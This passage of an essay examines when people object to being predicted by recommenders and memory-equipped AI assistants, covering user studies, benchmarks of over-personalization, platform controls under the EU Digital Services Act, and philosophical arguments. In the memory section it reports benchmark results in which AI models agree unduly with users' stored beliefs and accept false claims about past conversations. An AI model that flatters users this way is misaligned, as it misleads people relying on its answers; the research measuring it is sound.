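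The 77% is also less impressive than it looks, because the top category still matched for 62% of readers when Park randomly swapped their lists of interests. The average overlap with the swapped lists was 0.16. Readers' stated interests therefore helped predict what they clicked on, but only moderately.

About 65% of the clicks came from headline sections, where editors' choices and the day's events matter more than a reader's usual subjects. Someone who ticks "business" and then opens a story about an earthquake hasn't contradicted themselves, because they never said that business was all they wanted. The audit measured a real mismatch, but it can't show that readers clicked on things they had said they did not want.

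### An experiment to separate the explanations

Each explanation probably accounts for only some of the gaps. Broad questions could explain much of the news app's mismatch, but little of what Milli and colleagues or Khambatta and colleagues found, because their participants judged particular tweets and articles. Weak self-control fits the voluntary screen-time limits best. In most studies, however, the click and the question differ in several ways at once, including the time, the person's mood and who might see the answer. A better experiment would change these one at a time, using the same people and clips.

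| If the gap comes from | It should shrink when researchers |
|---|---|
| Questions that are too broad | ask about the particular clip |
| Answers given to look good | make the answers anonymous |
| Wishes that vary with the situation | ask at the hour and in the mood in which the person clicks |
| Weak self-control | let the person make a binding choice beforehand |

Changing wishes and weak self-control are the hardest to tell apart, because either could make Marit want one thing at breakfast and click on another at midnight. The researchers could ask her at six in the evening to choose what the app will offer her at midnight. If she knows that her mood will change and doesn't mind, she will keep the divorce clips, just as people who aren't hungry still buy food for dinner. If she expects to give in to something she would rather resist, she will block the clips.

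She might still misjudge at six what she will feel like later. With her agreement, the app could ignore the block on a few randomly chosen nights and ask her then whether she would rather it had kept the block in place. If she says yes while she is tired and the clip is in front of her, a change of mood can't explain her answer. The block also means going without the clips, so she is less likely to choose it just to sound sensible, particularly if the researchers can't see individual choices.

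### Which gaps show a second-order preference?

Many gaps between what people say they want and what they click on involve only first-order preferences. The reader who ticks "business" and opens a story about an earthquake is interested in both. Marit may like the cello in the morning and divorce stories at night, and see nothing wrong with either. Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't judge his own desires, could show the same pattern. A person who regrets clicking on a misleading headline wanted a good article and didn't get one, so they have no reason to disown the desire behind the click.

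People who reply to posts to argue are an in-between case. They may be happy with their desire to argue, but they don't want the company to treat it as a taste for what they are arguing against. That is a second-order preference in the wider sense used here, because it concerns how a system models them.

The clearest case is someone who wishes they didn't have a desire, or that it didn't decide what they do, and who acts on that wish when they can. Khambatta and colleagues came fairly close to this case by asking what people would "ideally" want to read, which was meant to capture the preferences people would like to have. But some participants may have taken "ideally" to mean "if I had more time and energy". Someone who would ideally read a long report on pensions, but is too tired, may not mind that they enjoy gossip.

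Marit's decision to block the divorce clips would be stronger evidence, though it too could have an ordinary explanation. She may just have to get up early, and so not want to watch anything at one in the morning, even a cello lesson. The researchers could test this by also letting her switch off the whole app at midnight. If she leaves it on and blocks only the divorce clips, she probably objects to what draws her in, not just to watching late.

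## When do people want an assistant to ignore what it knows about them?

A video app uses a person's history for every recommendation, but an assistant with memory can answer the same question with or without the facts it has stored about them. Researchers can therefore show people both answers and ask which they prefer.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such an experiment with 87 people. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that produced a profile of them and a list of their recent questions. They also entered events from their past month, such as a trip to the cinema. For each question, the researchers retrieved the nine stored items closest to it in meaning. One of three language models then answered the question twice, once with these items and once without them, and the participant compared the answers without knowing which was which.

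The researchers also varied the model's instructions, telling it to use memories where relevant and appropriate (ordinary), only where they would meaningfully improve the answer (conservative), or whenever possible (aggressive). Removing incomplete and careless responses left 821 judgments.

| | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
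| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

People were about evenly split under ordinary instructions. If each set of instructions received roughly a third of the judgments, the three-point gap there could easily be due to chance, but the fifteen-point gap under aggressive instructions probably isn't.

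People tended to prefer the answers with memory when GPT-5.2 or Claude wrote them, but rejected Gemini's by nearly two to one. All three models received personal facts in the same way, so people seem to have objected more to how the model used those facts than to the assistant having them.

These percentages don't describe everyday use. For each person, the researchers had a language model rank about 100 pairs of answers and kept the 15 in which memory had made the biggest difference. In most of the other pairs, the user might hardly have noticed that the assistant had a memory.

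Two published examples show how hard it is to tell why people chose as they did. One user asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the assistant had to ask what "them" meant, but with memory it worked out that the user meant three Spider-Man films and suggested one a night. The user slightly preferred the answer with memory. Another user asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. With memory, the assistant suggested noon, "since that's when you're typically most productive", but the user found the answer without memory much better and gave no reason. The remark about noon may have annoyed them, but the answer without memory was also more detailed, with a separate rehearsal that evening and time the next morning to check the file. Among the clearest preferences, people's choices were more strongly linked to an answer's headings and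 length than to any measure of how it used memory.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three human judges compared personalized answers with generic ones and rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better. They thought only about 20% of the stored facts mattered to a given question, while language models selected 40% to 60%. Openly mentioning a fact about the user made almost no difference to the ratings. But the judges were reading answers meant for other people, and someone who finds "given your anxiety" harmless in a stranger's answer might hate it in their own.

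### Facts from the wrong part of someone's life

Researchers have also built benchmarks, sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method, to find out how memory makes answers worse. The users are mostly simulated, and a language model does most of the scoring. Whether an answer is over-personalized depends on the user's judgment, so these tests can only measure faults that a real user would probably object to.

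One such fault is bringing up personal details that have nothing to do with the question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 1,700 questions written for 20 users. Adding any of four memory systems lowered a model's overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 for leaving out personal details when it had no memory system, and between 38 and 78 when it had one. A model without memory has no personal details to bring up, so its near-perfect score is expected, but the model with memory could have matched it by leaving them out.

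Hu and colleagues trace the problem partly to the memory systems, which retrieved stored facts even when none was very relevant to the question. On average, the models then gave each word of those facts more than twice as much weight as each word of the question.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine a related fault they call cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one area of life distorts an answer about another, for example when someone's schooldays affect an answer about their health. The researchers gave 18 models 200 questions designed to provoke leakage, 200 designed to provoke sycophancy (undue agreement with the user), and 100 that tested whether the models used a memory that would help.

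| Share of questions failed | Leakage | Sycophancy | Helpful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o leaked little, but it also missed more than half of the chances to be helpful. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and missed almost none, so a model can leave out irrelevant facts and still use the useful ones. Newer models may behave differently.

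The median of 53% overstates how often a user would see leakage. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find questions that models got wrong, and they counted a question as failed if any of three answers was bad. If each answer to a question has a probability f of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer in three is

1 − (1 − f)³

With f = 0.22, this is already about 0.53. So if all the questions are equally hard for a model, it could fail 53% of them while giving bad answers only 22% of the time. If it always fails the same questions and never the others, 53% of its answers are bad.

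An assistant can avoid leakage by ignoring nearly everything it knows about the user, but then it ignores helpful memories too. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the models only memories that closely resembled the question, average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but the share of questions on which the models failed to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

Grouping memories by topic is a less drastic remedy. Assistants often give the model memories as one long list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the list under headings such as health, employment and finance, without deleting anything. They tested seven models on the questions from PersistBench. Leakage fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points with eleven fixed headings, and by 8.8 points, from 56.2% to about 47%, when the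 sorting model could add its own headings, such as family. The models also became slightly better at using helpful memories.

Dividing the headings into subheadings helped less, with a reduction of 4.2 points. Grouping also works less well for facts that belong to more than one area, such as an illness that affects someone's job. Even with the best version, nearly half of these deliberately difficult questions got at least one bad answer.

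### A preference that does not apply today

A fact about a user can be related to a request and still be unsuitable for answering it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for music to help them sleep. The memory system retrieves the preference because both concern music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

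The RPEval benchmark pairs everyday questions with stored preferences. The model has to choose whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or base the whole answer on it. When the right choice was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time, while four language models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. The models rarely neglected a preference that mattered. When a question came with several preferences, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, and the models did so between 2% and 6% of the time.

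The figures in Feng and colleagues' study only partly support their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 (12%) did worse than GPT-4.1 (28%) and DeepSeek-V3 (38%), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst (6%).

People who use AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship, romance or role-play) describe similar mistakes. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight of them about memory. One had said they wanted something iced to cool down, and in its next message the companion reminded them not to have anything cold. Another user's companion broke off a life-or-death role-play scene to soothe a fear of thunder it remembered. A third was sometimes outgoing, but the companion treated them as introverted in every situation.

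People who complain about such answers want a better prediction. The companion relied on what the user usually wanted, which was not what they wanted this time. To get the iced drink right, it needed to give more weight to what the user had just said.

### Agreement that the user may enjoy

The sycophancy questions in PersistBench should get a neutral answer, but the assistant's memory contains the user's beliefs or their opinion of themselves. The median failure rate was 97.8%, though the same difficult selection and three-answer rule applied. Failures fell substantially when Pulipaka and colleagues switched the memories off. Grouping memories by topic hardly helped, probably because a user's belief about their talent for business has the same topic as a question about a business plan.

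Hu and colleagues also tested whether models would reject false claims about the past, such as a user's reference to a conversation that never took place. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 on these questions without a memory system, and between 22 and 27 with one.

It is less clear that people want an assistant to ignore their beliefs, because many people like being agreed with. Suppose Marit tells an assistant that she has a good eye for property, then asks whether a flat is overpriced. If she were shown a flattering answer and a neutral one, she might choose the flattering one. But the next morning, when she has to sign the contract, she might wish the assistant had ignored what she said about her eye for property. A choice between two answers, like a click, can reveal a preference that the person doesn't endorse.

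### True facts at the wrong moment

Sometimes a fact is correct and relevant to a person's life, but they don't want to hear it at that moment. Two days after a low mood, one of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a much worse case from about a decade earlier. Facebook showed a man an automatically generated "Year in Review" video he hadn't asked for, with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died of cancer.

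Even a tactful mention of past worries can spoil a celebration. Guo and colleagues wrote a test case about someone who had slept badly before an exam, thought the exam had gone well and wanted to celebrate. One model suggested putting aside the exam, the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which brought all three back up. With more detailed instructions about when to use memories, the same model mentioned only some recent tension and suggested a meal, a film or a walk.

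A welcome fact can also become tiresome through repetition. Hu and colleagues measure this by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then comparing the lists:

repetition score = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of answers)

The score measures variety as one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers. Suppose a user asks three different questions about free time and every answer mentions hiking. If the pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.72 without memory and between 0.54 and 0.63 with it. Tiresome repetition lowers the score, but so does welcome repetition, such as leaving meat out of every recipe for a vegetarian.

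*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the tiresome kind of over-personalization "fatigue". The benchmark also tests for socially inappropriate mentions, such as revealing a sensitive guess about the user. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues modelled 200 users on more than a million anonymized reactions to social media posts, and gave each user a simulated set of chats, posts and calendar entries. They describe an "over-personalization tax", in which models may overuse personal facts more as they get better at using them. Adding a memory system increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others, whereas in OP-Bench every memory system made it worse. Perhaps the results differ because the models in PersonaMem-v3 could look through a user's history even without a separate memory system.

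The companion users wanted to be remembered. One praised a companion for asking whether the batch of jasmine from last time had dried yet. Another liked a character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, as he had done before. Some were disappointed when an assistant didn't use information they had deliberately given it. One wanted the assistant to ask before using a memory, but Guo and colleagues point out that the question can itself be an unwelcome reminder, as "May I bring up your divorce?" would be.

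These experiences come from a few people who use chatbots for company, often in long role-plays. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may be much less patient with reminders of past conversations.

### Complaints about the dossier

Soon after ChatGPT began using his old chats in April 2025, the software developer Willison uploaded a photo of his dog and asked for a pelican costume (*I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, 2025). ChatGPT added the costume and a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked why the sign was there, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being in the town before.

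Willison was testing how well a model could work out where a photo had been taken when he realised that it could infer from earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay. He had to start again. The model's information about him was correct, but it ruined the test because he wanted to know what the model could do without it.

He also got ChatGPT to print its summary of him. It covered his interest in databases, his experiments with prickly pear syrup, his fondness for pelicans and the average length of his messages. He found the detail extraordinary, but was slightly reassured that the summary was sensible. His main complaint was that he had lost control of what the model reads before it answers. He often tries silly things with these models and doesn't want that to affect his work.

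He asked for memory that stays within a single project, and OpenAI introduced it in August 2025. Other users seem to want something similar. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people who used ChatGPT for software work, participants preferred memory tied to a project over memory about them personally. Project memory would keep pelicans out of a work chat, but the company could still know just as much about the user.

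People may also object that they never chose what the assistant remembers about them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that about 95% of 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory happened without a direct command from the user, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives a similar figure, 96%. Users who didn't ask for an entry may not mind it. Those who do mind are objecting to the data collection, even if every entry is right.

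### Do people mind that the assistant is right about them?

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, come closest to answering this. They built a tool that reads a person's ChatGPT history and lists what a language model could infer from it, including things the person never said. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. On average, they were comfortable with the inferences (4.0 on a five-point scale) and more curious than upset. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

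Inaccurate inferences made participants uncomfortable far more often than accurate ones did. Of the 166 inferences participants rated as accurate, 15 (9%) made them uncomfortable. They rated about 34 as inaccurate, and 22 of those (roughly two thirds) made them uncomfortable. In one case, a participant pasted in a job description and the tool mistook a detail in it for a fact about the participant.

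The 15 accurate but uncomfortable inferences tended to concern painful subjects, identities that could expose someone to discrimination, or unpublished research. One participant found it hard to be reminded of a period when she had been caring for someone while taking demanding courses. Another didn't want others to learn what was new in their unpublished work. Participants' comfort also depended on who used an inference. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside apps acted on it.

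Surprise also mattered, much as it did in the research on creepy recommendations. Inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising scored 1.74 for comfort, while intrusive ones that didn't surprise them scored 3.17.

The tool picked about half of the inferences because they looked sensitive, which probably raised the rate of discomfort. The choice of participants may have lowered it, because people who dislike being analysed are unlikely to give a research tool their chat history.

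This section sorts the findings by what people objected to or, for the benchmarks, what they would probably object to. Some sources appear more than once.

| Objection | Sources with evidence of it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is worse, or no better | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, Pulipaka and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, Willison | 8 |
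| The assistant shows knowledge at an unwelcome moment or in an unwelcome way | Jiang and colleagues (simulated users), Guo and colleagues, Monteiro and colleagues, Axios (one case, from Facebook) | 4 |
| The assistant has an accurate model of the person at all | None clearly | 0 |

The count partly reflects what researchers looked for, since a benchmark can detect bad answers but not whether someone minds being known. The closest thing to an objection to accuracy is the 23 inferences that participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated as accurate but not useful. One woman agreed with what the tool had inferred about how she plans, but couldn't see why the system would need that information. Another participant, who mainly used ChatGPT for work, didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions.

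Calling an inference useless is a fairly weak objection, and some of these people may not have minded the inference much. They had also just seen it on a screen, so they could have been reacting to the display. The person who used ChatGPT for work would presumably be happy for it to have a lot of information about their job. They wanted it to have none about their family, however good its guesses were, and worse guesses would hardly have pleased them more.

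## What do people do when they can turn personalization down?

Switching to a feed that ignores one's history takes more effort than telling a researcher that an inference is useless, and it may make the app worse, so people who switch probably care more than people who only complain. But people's use of these controls is nearly as hard to interpret as their complaints, because they may leave a control alone without approving of being predicted, or use it without objecting to being predicted.

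### A wizard, a warrior and a peasant

In November 2014 the film site MovieLens gave its users a menu of four recommenders, each presented as a character from role-playing games. The Peasant, labelled "non-personalized", used films' average ratings. The Warrior looked for films similar to those the user had liked, judging similarity by other people's ratings. The Wizard described every film and every user with 50 numbers and predicted a high rating where the two sets matched well. The Bard, meant for newcomers, used the groups of films a person had picked. Ekstrand and colleagues followed 3,005 existing users until the end of March 2015. MovieLens randomly assigned each of them to one of the first three recommenders and showed them a short notice about the menu.

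About a quarter of the users (748) changed recommender at least once, and 539 of them settled on a different one from the one they had been given. Most tried two or three and then stopped switching. The Wizard was the most common final choice, followed fairly closely by the Warrior, with the Peasant well behind. The labels make this ranking hard to interpret because, as Ekstrand and colleagues point out, people knew that the Peasant was not personalized, so they may have liked the idea of personalization more than the films it recommended. Either way, there is little sign that many of them wanted to avoid personalization.

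Judging by the published percentages, about 300 of the 748 people who switched had started with the Peasant, which ignores users' taste. If MovieLens divided its users evenly, roughly 1,000 people started there, and 700 of them never switched. Many of them probably didn't notice the menu or soon left, so not switching is weak evidence that they preferred the Peasant. Only 54.5% of people who never switched signed in again at least a week later, compared with 83.4% of those who switched.

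To check whether people who switched algorithms chose less accurate lists, Ekstrand and colleagues hid each person's five most recent ratings and ran the algorithms on the rest. The Wizard predicted the hidden ratings best and the Peasant worst, the same order as their popularity. But the Warrior was better at including at least one of the five films in a list of 24. By that measure, people who moved from the Warrior to the Wizard often chose the less accurate algorithm. I would not make much of this, because an algorithm can score well on the second measure by listing films that people had found anyway. An algorithm's accuracy for a particular person also didn't help to predict whether they would choose it.

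In another MovieLens experiment, users could adjust how popular their recommended films were. According to GroupLens' *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, Harper and colleagues' summary of their 2015 study, most people wanted more popular films and a minority wanted more obscure ones. Some left the list as it was, while others completely changed the top of it. People said the adjusted list fitted their preferences better than the original and was more helpful for finding something to watch. They may have rated it a little too favorably because they had adjusted it themselves, but they were using the control to correct the system's guesses.

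The two experiments' results on popularity seem to conflict, since more people chose the Wizard even though its lists contained the least popular films. Time may explain the difference, because Harper's participants compared an adjusted list with the original, whereas Ekstrand's could use an algorithm for months. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar films put people off mainly at first.

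### A setting that did not stay set

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives social media users a similar choice. Article 38 requires the largest online platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling, which means using a person's data to work out things about them. Meta's *New Features and Additional Transparency Measures* (2023) announced that people could view Stories and Reels only from accounts they follow, newest first. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's alternative was a feed of videos popular in the user's region.

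Even the regulator has trouble finding out how many people choose these feeds. Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling. Fabbri ends by asking whether people would use such controls if they worked.

On Facebook and Instagram, the controls for turning personalization down did not work very well. According to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*, Instagram hid its chronological feed behind the Instagram logo, and Facebook put its own in a different menu. Both apps returned to the personalized feed when users reopened them or moved to another section, so people had to find the chronological feed again each time. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District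 Court ruled that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to preserve people's choice (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). The judges wrote that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue".

Meta told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months, but introduced them for most Dutch users in about three, on 6 January 2026. In March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. In that appeal, Meta did not contest the finding of a breach, but it plans to do so in separate proceedings. It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

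Such a control can pass an audit even when hardly anyone can use it. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes the accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook under the DSA and found that its option to change recommender was "directly and easily accessible". The Dutch judges found that it wasn't. The paper argues that such audits check whether a control exists, but not whether people understand it or notice any difference after using it.

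### How 30% can look like 1%

Suppose that 30% of an app's users object to profiling enough to want it off. Before they show up in the company's figures, they have to know about the setting, get to the end of the menus and keep their choice in place:

uptake = share who object × share who know × share who manage to switch × share who keep it switched

If 30% of people want less personalization, 37% of those know about the setting, a fifth of those manage to switch, and half of those switch again after each reset, uptake is 0.30 × 0.37 × 0.20 × 0.50, or about 1.1%. Uptake would be the same if only 1.1% of people wanted less personalization and all of them found the setting and kept it on.

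I invented most of these numbers, but not the 37%, which is the share of TikTok users who knew about the app's screen-time tools, according to documents from US lawsuits that Chapman and Steinberg (2026) examine in *Measuring Risk*. These tools limit time rather than personalization, but they illustrate the effect of defaults. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77% to 91% of users had the daily screen-time reminder, which TikTok had switched on for everyone in 2023. Only about 1.5% used screen-time breaks and 0.7% to 1.8% used sleep reminders, which TikTok had not switched on for everyone. Yet in TikTok's own surveys, 20% to 59% of users had said they wanted more tools of this kind.

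The documents come mostly from the plaintiffs' side, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full opportunity to respond. Still, the documents contrast sharply with the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which most participants limited their own use. Those participants had volunteered for a study and had been offered the limits, whereas TikTok users had to go through seven steps to change their settings, according to an expert for the plaintiffs.

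TikTok may not have wanted the tools to work too well. According to the plaintiffs, its leadership would accept at most a 5% drop in the time minors and very heavy users spent on the app. A company that earns money from attention has little reason to make effective controls easy to find, so their low use partly reflects the company's preferences.

High figures can mislead too. The 91% includes people who dismiss the reminder without reading it. An undated TikTok study of a different tool found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of videos suggesting they take a break.

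### Less prediction and a worse app

Even if the setting were prominent and kept the user's choice, switching it would change several things at once. Someone who chooses Meta's version without profiling also loses Reels from strangers. TikTok's version replaces videos chosen for the user with videos that are popular nearby. Bits of Freedom complained that Meta had removed important functions from its non-profiled feed, but the appeal court set the point aside because the group had not attached a claim to it.

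Suppose Marit values her profiled feed at 10 points and the chronological one at 6, and switching would also lose her Reels from strangers, which she values at another 2. She will switch only if escaping the predictions is worth more than 6 points to her. If she stays, the company can infer that escaping them is worth no more than 6, but she may still dislike profiling quite a lot.

Experiments that assign people to a chronological feed avoid the problem of settings hidden in menus, but they still change several things at once. For example, people spent less time on Twitter with a chronological feed, but they may have been bored, or they may have caught up with their friends and been glad to stop. The tweet ratings that Milli and colleagues collected don't show which explanation is right, since users preferred the ranked tweets only slightly, and didn't prefer them when the subject was politics.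 Someone who mostly reads about politics might therefore prefer the chronological feed for reasons unrelated to being predicted.

### Training the algorithm by hand

People can also influence a recommender without opening any settings, by changing what they click on. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe the difference between a naive and a strategic user. A naive user reacts to each item in the way they enjoy most at the time. A strategic user chooses reactions that make the total

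U(item 1, reaction 1) + U(item 2, reaction 2) + … + U(item T, reaction T)

as large as possible, where U is their enjoyment, T is the number of items they expect to see, and each reaction may change which items come later.

Suppose Marit would get 3 points of enjoyment from a cat video. She believes that watching it will fill her feed with cat videos worth 1 point each, while skipping it will keep her usual mix, worth 2 points each. With n videos still to come, watching is worth 3 + n points and skipping is worth 2n, so she skips the cat video whenever she expects more than three further videos. The company records a skip, even though she wanted to see the video. People may therefore skip videos strategically, as well as out of defiance or boredom.

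Cen and colleagues tested this with a music player they had built. They analysed 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. About half expected personalized recommendations at the end, while the rest were told that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the rest no such information. The player actually chose all the songs at random, regardless of what people did.

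People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked listening time. People expecting recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those not expecting any, and skipped three more within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening so that the algorithm would have more data on their tastes.

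People who were told about listening time pressed the buttons less than people who were told nothing, although their message didn't mention the buttons. That is hard to explain as obedience, even if participants who were told about likes may have taken their message as a request to press the buttons. If people responded to the messages to get better recommendations, those expecting recommendations should have responded more strongly, but Cen and colleagues found no clear evidence that they did. Perhaps participants who weren't expecting recommendations were following habits from Spotify.

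Afterwards the researchers asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and about 47% described doing so. This figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of what to say.

One respondent who loves punk gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated so that they would get more punk. Others opened friends' links in a private browsing window or a second account, withholding that data to keep their recommendations accurate.

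One YouTube user instead likes videos they dislike, dislikes videos they like, subscribes to dozens of channels and leaves the room while something plays. "I try to be purposefully unpredictable," they wrote, adding that they hoped the algorithm wouldn't know exactly what they wanted. The reason they gave was that they wanted plenty of new videos and were tired of seeing the same rubbish over and over. They seem to have objected to repetitive recommendations more than to being predicted, so a recommender that offered more variety could have made this effort unnecessary.

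### Walking away, and wiping the record

Some people stop using the system for a while. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), twelve participants said they had stopped using an app or moved to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. One found his feed full of AI after watching a couple of videos about OpenAI. He stayed away for a time and saw less of it when he returned. Another described such a break as letting the system "cool down". The company might count either user as lost or busy, but both were trying to change what the system predicted they would like. The study also interprets such breaks partly as a wish to regain control and depend less on the feed, which better recommendations might not satisfy.

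Several of Cen and colleagues' participants tried to make the algorithm forget their recent history by playing music they didn't normally listen to. A reset button would do this faster. But a person might press it because they had changed, because a child had borrowed their phone, or because they wanted the company to know less about them. In the first two cases, the person would want the system to start learning again at once.

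None of the work described here counts how many people switch off or delete an assistant's memory. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because removing a single fact from ChatGPT can take several steps. One determined user could account for several deletions, and a user who gave up after the first step would seem satisfied with whatever memory remained. Even a knowledgeable critic may want to restrict memory without giving it up, as Willison did when he asked for memory confined to a project.

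### When many people use a control

TikTok reported that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out keywords or hashtags by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg reply that nobody can tell from this number whether the tool works. The number also doesn't show why people used it. Someone who filters out the name of a series to avoid spoilers gives TikTok information it could not easily have guessed, which should improve the recommendations. Even if every user filtered out ten words, the reason could simply be that TikTok had been guessing badly.

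If many people chose a chronological feed, their choice would be just as ambiguous. Marit might give that feed 13 points instead of 6 if she mainly wanted news from her friends. After losing 2 points for the missing Reels, it would still score 11 against 10 for her profiled feed, so she would prefer it without objecting to prediction. Others may switch before an election because they don't want a company choosing their news. They would be objecting to how the company uses its predictions.

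Because of the Dutch ruling, Dutch users now have a setting that is easier to reach and keeps their choice, while people elsewhere in the EU still have the old one. Meta also kept about 4% of users on the old version until at least mid-March 2026 because of technical problems. If Meta published how many people in each group chose the feed without profiling, the difference would give some idea of how much the old design reduced uptake. The 4% would be an especially good comparison if Meta had picked them at random, but it may have picked the people whose apps were causing trouble.

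To find out what people were choosing, Meta would have to offer the changes separately. One switch could put posts in chronological order, and another could turn off profiling while keeping Reels from strangers. People who used only the first would mostly want a different order. Those who used only the second would be accepting less suitable videos to avoid profiling, although they might object to the data used for it rather than to being predictable.

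## Which objections to being predicted should a system respect?

Suppose Marit also uses a music app that guesses her mood from the time of day and what she has been playing. After a week of sad piano music, she uses a setting to ask the app to stop guessing. Over the next month she skips 35% of songs, up from 20%. A company that went by her behaviour might decide that she had been better off before and quietly start guessing again. If it went by her request, it would leave the guessing off despite the extra skips.

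She may be skipping more because the songs are worse, or to teach the app her tastes, as some of Cen and colleagues' listeners did. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a third possibility, in which people sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose so that their tastes don't drift too far. Even if the company knew why she was skipping, it would still have to decide how much weight to give her request.

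### Correct guesses about private matters

A guess can be intrusive even if it is right. If a neighbour reads Marit's diary and learns that she is unhappy, the diary's accuracy doesn't excuse the neighbour. A company that infers her unhappiness from the music she listens to learns the same thing, and she has no more say in it. On this view, accuracy makes the intrusion worse, because a wrong guess would not have revealed how she feels.

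The comparison isn't perfect, because the neighbour had to open the diary. A colleague who notices Marit's red eyes and concludes that she has been crying has done nothing wrong. But the colleague made one guess on one afternoon and has nothing to sell her. According to a leaked Facebook strategy document cited by Brown, the company could work out when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or like a "failure". Marit chose those songs to hear them, and she might reasonably object to a company using them to find out when she is low.

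Casey Doyle, a philosopher whose argument Brown discusses, raises a different objection, which could apply even to facts that nobody minds sharing. Doyle's example is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that predicted its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. Doyle thinks it would be wrong for the wearer to announce that they are angry on the basis of the band's prediction. A person's beliefs, desires and intentions are up to that person, and a forecast based on similar people treats them as facts about a group.

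Doyle's argument applies only to people who accept such a verdict without reflection. The music app never tells Marit that she is sad, although it acts on that guess without giving her a chance to disagree. The argument seems weaker for moods than for intentions. Marit is the final authority on whether she intends to leave her husband, but she can be irritable without noticing, and he may well notice before she does.

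### Forecasts that close off a future

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, worries about what forecasts do to people. In *Prophecy*, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss a job applicant whom a hiring program judges unemployable. If other employers use similar programs, they also reject the applicant, whose failure to find work then seems to confirm the forecast. Suppose such a program rejects 100 people, 40 of whom would have done well, and nobody hires any of them. If the seller counts everyone who stays unemployed as a correct rejection, the program will appear 100% accurate even though it was wrong about 40 people.

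Employers can also treat a probability as a certainty. In *If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?*, Véliz gives the example of someone with a 75% chance of being a bad employee. A company with safer candidates won't hire this person, despite the 25% chance that they wouldn't be a bad employee.

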